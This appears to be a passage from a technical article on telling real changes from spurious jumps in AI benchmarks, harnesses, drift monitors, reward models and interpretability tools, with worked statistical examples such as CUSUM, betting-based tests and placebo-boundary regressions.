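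But without the step-by-step instruction, the June version scored slightly higher than the March one, 32 percent against 27. The drop therefore depends on how the model responds to one instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it mostly acquires in its original training, from its behavior, which fine-tuning can change. By that distinction, GPT-4 may have kept the ability to count happy numbers and stopped using it for this prompt. The tests don't establish that it kept the ability, since nobody found a prompt that restored the old accuracy.

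The code test is easier to interpret. Given 50 easy programming problems, GPT-4 wrote code that ran and passed the tests for 52 percent of them in March and 10 percent in June. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. Chat windows use these marks to display code, but they stop it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, GPT-4 scored 52 percent in March and 70 percent in June.

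So the same answers show either a collapse or an improvement. The collapse is too large to be chance, but the improvement is nine problems out of 50, which chance might explain. The collapse is spurious if the reference variable is programming skill, though it was real for anyone whose software ran the answers directly. The prompt had also asked for the code alone.

Chen and colleagues also ran a useful control. GPT-3.5 changed 27 percent of its answers to an opinion survey between the March and June versions, but only 2.8 percent between two runs of the March version and 7 percent between two runs of the June version. Like a placebo boundary, this control shows how much answers vary when the model hasn't changed, but it can't reveal a badly chosen set of questions. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) described the wider problem as deciding whether a test measures something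 intrinsic to the model or an artifact of the prompt.

### One model with two scores

The software around a model, often called a harness, can influence it as much as the prompt does. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in an adapted setup and 70.3 percent in the standard one. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score measures how efficiently a model completes the levels compared with first-time human players.

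OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the game's record when it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the setup to keep the reasoning and use summaries instead of deletions, which raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games.

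ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, gives results for both setups at each level of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

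The score varies by 45 points with reasoning effort in the standard setup, but by only about 3 in the adapted one, because every score there is close to the maximum. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score rose by 7.6 points in the standard setup but by only 0.1 in the adapted one. Metrics can therefore hide real changes when scores are near the maximum, as well as exaggerate changes when they use a threshold.

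Comparing scores across setups produces false jumps. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in September, without giving the setup for either. The first figure comes from the standard setup, where GPT-6 scored 62.7 percent. About 37 points of the apparent 92-point rise therefore come from the change of setup. The remaining 55 points are still a very large improvement in two months, so The Next Web's title, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the setup's effect.

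The setup can reverse a ranking. In the same list, GPT-6.2 leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100 percent to 97.72 percent, but Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2 percent to 70.3 percent in the standard setup.

The two setups use different reference variables, and neither gives the true score. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard harness by arguing that a common method, without any provider's special settings, makes comparisons fair. OpenAI prefers settings that match how people use its models. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but an adapted setup has no natural limit on what it may include. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.35 percent on the public games with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program. They also used a higher reasoning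 effort to rerun every game with a score below 80 and kept the better result, which tends to raise a score even if the second run is no better on average.

### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

Even with a fixed test and a fixed setup, scores vary from day to day. Suppose a company tests its model every morning and raises an alarm if the result would occur less than 5 percent of the time in an unchanged model. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

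1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

Over a year, the company should expect about 18 false alarms. It could divide the 5 percent among the 30 tests, which brings the chance of any false alarm back below 5 percent. But each test then needs much stronger evidence, and the method doesn't work for a monitor that has no planned end.

Retesting all the data collected so far each day is less harmful, because successive tests share data. The chance of a false alarm is still about 19 percent after ten tests at the 5 percent level, and it approaches certainty if testing continues indefinitely.

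A common alternative is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. To watch for a drop in accuracy, let zₜ be the number of standard deviations by which day t's score falls short of its normal level. The rule keeps a running total:

Sₜ = the larger of 0 and (Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k removes ordinary variation and is usually set to half the size of the drop that matters. Since S can't go below zero, good days in the past don't offset a later decline.

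For example, suppose a model normally scores 80 percent with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the company sets k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79 | 76 | 75 | 76 | 74 | 75 | 74 | 75 |
| z | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| S | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 |

No single day is bad enough to fail a test at the 5 percent level, but the rule raises an alarm on day 8.

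Engineers judge such rules by their average run length, the average time until an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a real change. The following figures are for independent, normally distributed daily scores and a monitor that looks only for drops.

| Rule | Days to a false alarm | Days to detect a drop of 1 standard deviation | Days to detect a drop of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
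| Daily test at the 5% level | 20 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Daily test at the 0.11% level | 930 | 52 | 1.2 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 336 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 930 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

At the same false-alarm rate, CUSUM detects a small lasting drop five times as fast as a strict daily test. It is slightly slower to detect a sudden collapse, so a company might use both.

Even with an average run length of 930 days, the chance of a false alarm within the first year is about a third. A company that follows 100 independent metrics with this rule should expect a false alarm about every nine days.

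### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

Some tests allow continuous checking and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and can place only bets that wouldn't make money on average if the claim were true. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if nothing has changed, the bettor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, no matter how often anyone checks it.

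Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and the company worries about a fall to 70 percent. It can multiply its money by the ratio of the two probabilities:

after a right answer: × 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875

after a wrong answer: × 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5

If accuracy is still 80 percent, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. If accuracy is 70 percent from the start, the money grows by about 2.8 percent per question and reaches 20 units after roughly 106 questions.

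This guarantee makes the test slow to detect a change that comes late. While the model works normally, the bettor usually loses about 2.5 percent per question. After 1,000 normal questions almost nothing is left, and it would take about another 1,020 questions at 70 percent accuracy to reach 20 units. CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting its total fall below zero, which is like refilling the bettor's money whenever it runs low. But it loses the lifetime guarantee, because a bettor with unlimited refills will eventually reach 20 units by luck.

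The choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm would end a contract with a supplier, a lifetime limit of 5 percent is useful. If it only prompts an engineer to look at a dashboard, one false alarm every few years does little harm, and fast detection matters more.

### Slow trends and days that resemble each other

All these calculations assume a model of an unchanged system, usually a constant average with independent variation around it. Real data often violate both assumptions.

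Suppose a score falls by 0.1 points a day for 100 days. An analyst who suspects that an update on day 50 caused a break compares the averages before and after, and finds a difference of 5 points, which would easily pass a statistical test. But with a steady trend, the difference is 5 points wherever the analyst puts the cut. If the score had instead been constant except for a 5-point drop on day 50, a cut at day 25 would give a difference of only 3.3 points. A step in the middle explains 75 percent of the variance in a straight-line trend, so software that can fit only a constant or a single break will report a break.

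The score did fall in this example, but the date is spurious. That matters because someone will look for a cause on that day.

Correlation between scores on nearby days causes a different error. A chatbot's users may ask harder questions during exam season, so one bad day makes the next more likely to be bad. If the correlation between successive days is 0.8 and fades steadily as days get further apart, the average over a long period has three times the standard deviation it would have with independent days. A test that treats the days as independent and is designed for a 5 percent false-alarm rate will then have a rate of about 51 percent. A run of bad days looks like a lasting drop, although the score will drift back without any repair.

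Collecting more questions per day doesn't help, because all the questions on one day share the same conditions. The monitor has to estimate normal variation from past periods of the same length as those it compares.

### Silent changes behind an interface

Many companies use a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the provider's computers and receive a response. These companies can't compare the internals of two versions of the model, as crosscoders do. The provider may change the model without notice, for example to block a new way around its safety rules, or may change the hardware it runs on.

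Benchmarks are an expensive way to detect small changes in a model, because such changes alter few answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses log probabilities instead. A model calculates a probability for each possible token before picking one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These values can shift even when the chosen token stays the same. The method detects changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

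The log probabilities also vary when the model has not changed. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's computers process many users' requests together and may add numbers in a different order depending on the number of requests. A monitor that raised an alarm at every difference would do so constantly, so the method uses simple statistics to separate this variation from a change in the model.

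Only some APIs return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method called B3IT that needs only the answers. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts where the model is almost evenly divided between two next tokens. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, then determines how sensitive the test is. If d is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens, and T is the temperature, the first token's share of the two is

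P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose an update moves d from 0.01 to −0.01. At a temperature of 1, P falls from 50.25 to 49.75 percent. To detect this change 80 percent of the time with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a monitor would need about 157,000 answers from each version. At a temperature of 0.01, P falls from 73 to 27 percent, and about 15 answers from each version would be enough.

On TinyChange, a benchmark of small changes to models, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities. It cost one thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only answers. In this controlled test, the researchers knew which models had changed. In daily use, a monitor also has to handle changes that nobody has confirmed, and a prompt stops being a border input once the model has moved away from the border.

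B3IT deliberately uses the kind of threshold that makes exact match misleading. This is appropriate if the reference variable is whether the provider changed anything at all. But the size of the monitor's response gives almost no information about the size of the change, because a tiny update can flip the answer completely. Rounding errors are also most likely to flip answers for inputs near the threshold, so the monitor has to compare the distributions of repeated answers and can't rely on one unexpected token.

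A new kind of processor might set off the same alarm as a new model. A scientist reproducing an experiment may want to know about both, while a company running a help desk probably cares only if the answers get worse.

### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Monitors that compare inputs have the same problem. If a hospital begins to treat more young patients, the data change and an ordinary shift detector raises an alarm, even though a model that predicts deaths may do better on young patients than on old ones. Programs that compare satellite images make a similar mistake when they mark brown grass as a change. An input monitor can also miss real harm. If a better treatment arrives, the patients look the same as before, but the model now overestimates their risk.

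Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed a method in 2021 that follows the model's errors instead of its inputs. It raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance the user has chosen. It works in three steps:

1. Use labelled examples from before deployment to calculate an upper limit for the original error rate.
2. Add the tolerance to get an alarm line.
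3. Check labelled examples from deployment continuously, and raise an alarm when a lower limit for the current error rate is above the line.

The lower limit has to stay valid under constant checking, so the third step can use the same kind of bet as before. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the probabilities that the first and second limits are wrong.

Suppose a model was wrong on 10 percent of 2,000 examples. A standard bound puts its true error rate below 13 percent, with a 2.5 percent chance of being mistaken. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm threshold is 18 percent. The company bets against the claim that the error rate is 18 percent or lower, choosing bets that would do best if it were 30 percent, and raises an alarm when its money has grown 40-fold. This adds a 2.5 percent chance of a mistake, so the total chance of a false alarm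 is at most 5 percent.

If the true error rate rises to 30 percent at the start of deployment, the alarm comes after about 87 labelled examples on average. If it rises only to 20 percent, the bets lose money on average and the monitor probably won't raise an alarm, although the error rate has doubled. Smaller bets would eventually detect an error rate of 20 percent but would take longer to detect one of 30 percent. No bet can reliably detect a rise to 17 percent, which is above the intended tolerance but below the line, because 2,000 examples leave some doubt about the original error rate.

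The method also needs correct labels soon after each prediction. If a model predicts whether a patient will die within a year, the hospital must wait a year to confirm that the patient survived. In 2024, Salim Amoukou and colleagues extended the approach by training a second model to estimate which predictions are wrong, and tracking those estimates instead of confirmed errors. This removes the delay, but the second model was trained on past errors. If a better treatment changes who survives while patients' records look the same, the second model's estimates won't reflect the first model's new errors.

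## How to test a feature, reward or monitor for false changes

A feature, score or alarm may jump because the reference variable x changed, because the system reacts strongly to everything, or because the test inputs differ in some way the investigator overlooked. The following procedure rules out such explanations one at a time. It works for features, rewards and monitors because each produces a response D to a pair of inputs, and the investigator can compare D with the distance between the inputs on x.

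1. Name x and its scale in writing before looking at any responses. This prevents the investigator from picking an x afterwards that makes the jump look right or wrong.
2. Build pairs of inputs that differ by equal amounts of x, some on one side of the suspected boundary and some across it. The crossing pairs then can't have larger responses just because they are further apart.
3. Fit D = a + b × distance + c × crossing, where "crossing" is 1 for pairs that span the boundary and 0 for the others. The slope b is the system's ordinary sensitivity and c is the extra response at the boundary, so a system that is merely sensitive has a large b and a c near zero.
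4. Repeat the fit at placebo boundaries. If c is just as large there, the system responds unevenly everywhere and the suspected boundary isn't special.
5. Re-encode the inputs so that the artificial boundary moves while x stays the same. If the jump moves too, it comes from the encoding. If it stays where it was, it comes from x or from something the system learned about x.
6. Plant a real change of known size and check that the system detects it. This rules out a system that passes the other steps by ignoring everything.
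7. Run the test on a null system, such as a model compared with itself or a network with random weights. A jump there comes from the test or the design of the network, and not from anything the model learned.
8. Intervene by removing the jump, and see whether behavior changes. This rules out a jump that appears in a measurement but affects nothing else.

| | Feature | Reward | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
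| x | the quantity a numeral stands for | the quality of an answer | a model's accuracy |
| D | distance between activations | difference between scores | rise in the alarm statistic |
| Boundary | an extra digit | a time or token limit | a new test setup |
| Re-encoding | number words, another tokenizer | a different limit | the same model in both setups |
| Intervention | patch the activation | train on the corrected reward | replay past decisions without the alarm |

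When x doesn't change, as in reWordBench's meaning-preserving rewordings, the distance term drops out of the fit. Testing a monitor that adds up evidence over time, such as CUSUM, requires sequences of days instead of pairs.

### A worked example with invented data

Suppose a language model reads nurses' notes on a hospital ward, and a monitor raises an alarm when the model's activation for a patient's weight changes too much overnight. The example is useful because software can find the right answer by subtracting the two weights. The staff suspect that the monitor overreacts when a patient passes 100 kg, where the number gains a digit. All figures are invented.

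The reference variable is weight in kilograms. The investigator takes 160 notes and makes a pair from each by changing only the weight. Half of the pairs cross 100 kg (for example, 99.4 and 100.4) and half don't (for example, 97.4 and 98.4). No pair contains 100.0, because round numbers are unusually common in text and the model may treat them differently. Each cell of the table shows the average response over 20 pairs.

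| Distance | Same side | Across 100 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 kg | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 kg | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 kg | 2.6 | 4.4 |

Least squares gives a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 2.0. Because both columns contain the same distances, c is the difference between their averages, 3.75 and 1.75. Since c/b = 4, crossing the boundary has the same effect as an extra 4 kg.

The investigator then repeats the fit at 20 placebo boundaries, ten between 72 and 90 kg and ten between 110 and 128 kg. The placebo values of c range from −0.3 to 0.4, with the largest at 90, where the tens digit changes. If single responses vary around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of c is 0.5 × √(1/80 + 1/80), or 0.08. The placebo values vary more than that, so other features of the numerals must affect the response. It is therefore better to compare 2.0 with the placebo values than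 with zero.

A formula that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends for comparisons with randomised networks also works here:

p = (1 + number of placebo values at least as large as c) ÷ (number of placebos + 1)

None of the 20 placebo values reaches 2.0, so p is 1/21, or 0.048. This assumes that if nothing special happens at position 100, it is no more likely than any other position to have the largest c.

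Next, the investigator converts the weights to pounds. The numeral then gains a digit at 100 pounds, or 45.4 kg, and keeps three digits before the decimal point around 100 kg. The value of c falls to 0.2 at 100 kg, within the placebo range, and rises from 0.1 to 1.9 at 45.4 kg. The jump moved to where the numeral gains a digit, so the format causes it. If it had stayed at 100 kg, the model might have learned it from notes about patients who receive different care above that weight.

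The investigator plants real changes of 4 kg, which the monitor should detect, and counts any alarm after a 1 kg change as false. The table shows how often D exceeds each of two possible thresholds if responses are normally distributed around the fitted line.

| Overnight change | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, same side (false alarm) | 2% | 0% |
| 1 kg, across 100 kg (false alarm) | 98% | 16% |
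| 4 kg, same side (detection) | 84% | 2% |
| 4 kg, across 100 kg (detection) | 100% | 98% |

Suppose 5 percent of the 1 kg changes and 20 percent of the 4 kg changes cross 100 kg. Raising the threshold then cuts the overall false-alarm rate from 7 percent to 0.8 percent, but also cuts the detection rate from 87 percent to 21 percent. Most of the remaining detections happen only because the patient crossed 100 kg. The alarm depends directly on D, so the last step needs no separate experiment to show that the jump affects behavior.

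### Repairs that only make the system less sensitive

A developer could try to repair the monitor by retraining the model, which might halve every response. A more precise repair might subtract 2.0 from the response whenever the numeral gains a digit. The table compares the two repairs at a threshold of 2.

| Version | b | c | c ÷ b | False alarms, 1 kg across 100 kg | Detection, 4 kg on the same side |
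|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 | 98% | 84% |
| All responses halved | 0.25 | 1.0 | 4 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Boundary effect subtracted | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 84% |

Both repairs eliminate nearly all the false alarms at the boundary. But halving every response has the same effect as doubling the threshold, so the monitor is no better at telling a real change from a false one. The ratio c ÷ b shows this because it doesn't depend on the scale of the responses. An investigator should report b along with the ratio, since a system that ignores x has a slope b of zero and no meaningful ratio.

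A small test can also make a repair look successful. With only five pairs on each side of the boundary, the standard error of c would be about 0.32, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with anything from −0.6 to 0.6. If the ward can tolerate a boundary effect equivalent to 1 kg, c must be below 0.5, and this test can't establish that. With 80 pairs on each side, the range is −0.16 to 0.16, which is narrow enough to rule out an effect of 0.5. The review *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) similarly suggests that checks for balance between groups should assume the groups differ and require evidence that they are alike.

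### Checks from econometrics

Regression discontinuity design, which dates from 1960, estimates the effect of a rule that has a cutoff. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* illustrates it with Turkish municipalities where an Islamic party narrowly won or lost the 1994 mayoral election. Municipalities where the party barely won should be similar to those where it barely lost, so a jump in a later outcome at the cutoff suggests the election result caused it. Women's educational attainment was about 3 percentage points higher where the party won, although the confidence interval included zero.

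The placebo cutoff is one of the method's several checks. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* recommends testing placebo cutoffs above and below the real one separately, so that the real jump doesn't affect the comparison. This is why no placebo pair in the ward example crosses 100 kg.

Researchers also look for jumps in things the rule can't have affected. The 1994 election could not have changed a town's population that year, and the guide finds almost no jump in it. On the ward, this check would matter if the investigator used real pairs of notes instead of editing the weights. If the length of the notes also jumped at 100 kg, heavier patients' notes would differ in more than the recorded weight.

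A third check is to vary the bandwidth, the range of data around the cutoff used in the fit. In the ward data, c is 2.0 both for changes of 1 or 2 kg and for changes of 3 or 4 kg. If c grew with the range, the response might be curved, and fitting a straight line would make some of the curve look like a jump.

The "donut hole" check leaves out the observations nearest the cutoff, because people who manipulate their scores usually end up just on the better side of it. Here, leaving out the weights from 99 to 101 kg instead shows whether the response shifts for all weights above 100 kg or only spikes near that round number. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) advises keeping the original bandwidth, so that only the missing observations can change the result.

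The analogy fails in several places. The standard method compares the values that an outcome approaches from each side of the cutoff. A test with whole numbers can't do this because no whole number lies between 9 and 10. The estimated jump therefore includes the ordinary change in the outcome from 9 to 10, unless the investigator makes an assumption about the size of that change. Using decimals solves this problem for weights, but consecutive model versions have nothing between them to test.

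In another respect, testing a learned system is easier than studying a town. A tester can show the system the same weight in kilograms and in pounds, whereas a researcher can't observe the same election both won and lost. Changing the units moves the boundary without changing the weight, so it gives stronger evidence than any of the borrowed checks.

A jump can also pass these checks without being spurious. The jumps in death rates that Lengerich and colleagues found at treatment thresholds could pass all of them, and those jumps are correct for a manager forecasting deaths.

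### Comparing a system with itself

A self-comparison shows how large D can be when nothing has changed. It should repeat every random part of the procedure, because otherwise the test is too easy to pass. For example, Delta-Crosscoder tested two identical copies of a model, so there were no activation differences that the method could have mistaken for a change.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model and data from different random starting points. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features. A researcher who trained one SAE before a model update and another after it could therefore find that most features appeared to have changed, even if the update did nothing. Latent Scaling reduces this risk by checking each latent against the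 earlier model's activations.

The scores that researchers use to compare SAEs are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test in a standard suite five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, Chanin calculated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is reliable at the 95 percent level:

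minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93 × s

The variation between SAEs was below 0.01 for the steadiest measures. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether removing latents damages a classifier for one concept while sparing the others. In one setting, its variation was 0.083 and its average score was only 0.094, so a new SAE could score nearly twice the average by chance.

A score can be repeatable and still be wrong, and a self-comparison can't detect this kind of error. In another setting, the same measure fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

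### Networks with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. The test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compares the maps from before and after. Random weights erase learning but keep the network's design, so a map that stays the same can't show what the network learned.

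Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They randomised Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in several ways. One version replaced all the weights with random values that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised the rest. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token was repeated.

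For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of when the latent fires, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments were about the same for the trained network and the random ones, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In small models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

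Heap and colleagues did separate the trained model from the random networks with one measure, the entropy of each latent's activity, which is how widely that activity spreads over different tokens. A latent that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random networks. The random networks' latents mostly detected one or a few particular tokens, which are easy to describe and recognise.

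Replies in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made much the same point. One noted that all three example features from random networks were of this simple kind. Another accepted the results but attributed them partly to the method of writing and scoring descriptions. In 2023, Anthropic researchers had already examined SAE features from a random one-layer model and couldn't make sense of most that responded to more than one token. The forum replies don't really conflict with the paper, which doesn't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, but they mean a high average score is poor evidence of learned features.

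Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE and left the language model intact. In their mildest version, each latent's direction starts random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 on the description test and 0.73 on a test of editing facts. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

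But a similarity of 0.8 still lets a latent move a lot. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any useful direction is nearly at right angles to a random one, yet a latent that starts in a random direction and moves as far as the rule allows can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the useful one. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the SAEs did clearly worse, explaining 58 percent of the variance instead of 85 percent in one comparison.

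Their test with planted features is harder to dismiss. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these directions while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

The result of a test also depends on the choice of null system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity because it didn't correct for the large number of tests it ran. The paper reports a similar problem with probes trained on the language model BERT to detect whether a film review is positive. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes trained on 100 random versions of the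 model.

In a second experiment, the embeddings of a small Pythia model already contained much of the information needed to locate a place on a map. Randomising the later layers destroyed only some of it. A researcher who wants to know what those layers add should therefore keep the embeddings in the null system.

These controls show where a jump at a numeral comes from. If a fully random network also has the jump, the format is enough to produce it. If the jump appears only when the trained embeddings are present, the model learned it in the embeddings. Llama encodes 9 and 10 as single tokens with arbitrary labels, so a fully random copy shouldn't show a jump between them, but a random copy of Mistral might, because Mistral uses an extra token. A learned jump can be just as spurious as one from the format, so knowing the origin isn't enough to tell whether the response is right.

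Testing a method by comparing its output on a trained network with its output on a random one can also be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Two common kinds of saliency map both passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the right answer. A method can therefore fail this test because the images are too simple to show the difference between the two networks.

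### Control tasks for probes

Probes raise a similar doubt, because a powerful probe may learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task with random answers. If the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined

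selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe was no better at finding grammatical information but much better at memorising.

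*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that using random labels doesn't guarantee that the activations lack information about them. If the activations identify each word, a probe can use that to find the word's random label. In the paper's experiments, one method scored as the least selective on control tasks, while other tests suggested the opposite.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control for this shortcut gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled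 ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

The same idea helps test a suspected boundary. A probe that separates the numbers below 10 from the rest may separate those below 14 just as well. Training one probe on each split and comparing their accuracy on numbers they haven't seen shows whether 10 is special.

### How the procedure can mislead

The pairs may differ in a way that nobody measured. Going from 99.9 to 100.0 changes both the length of the numeral and all its digits, so the test should include the step from 89.9 to 90.0, which changes every digit but not the length. Rewards have the same problem, because answers that run past a token limit often belong to harder questions, and a lower score beyond the limit may partly reflect that difficulty. Cutting the same answers at several limits avoids this.

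Re-encoding can introduce new differences. Switching to another tokenizer usually means switching to another model with different training data. Writing numbers as words avoids changing the model, but it introduces other breaks, such as the one between "twenty" and "twenty-one".

An investigator can also choose x to get the desired verdict. If the hospital moves patients over 100 kg to a stronger bed, the monitor's jump looks correct when x is the bed the patient needs, but spurious when x is the patient's weight. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its framework can't prevent such choices and recommends that researchers report them. Recording the choice in advance is a stronger safeguard. Cacioli publicly registered eight hypotheses before collecting data, including the prediction that the boundary formula would not fit better at 15 or 150.

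Reusing the same inputs in several pairs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 17 numbers from 4 to 20 form 136 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because an odd activation for 10 affects all 16 pairs that contain it. A permutation test should therefore shuffle the numbers, as Cacioli's did, and not the pairs. The ward example avoids the problem by making each pair from a separate note.

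Finally, testing many boundaries produces false discoveries by chance, just as checking a monitor every day does. Dividing a 5 percent false-positive rate among 20 boundaries requires a p-value below 0.0025 at each one, which the placebo formula can't give with fewer than 400 placebos. Few tests can include that many, so it is more practical to find a suspicious boundary with one set of inputs and then test only that boundary with a new set.
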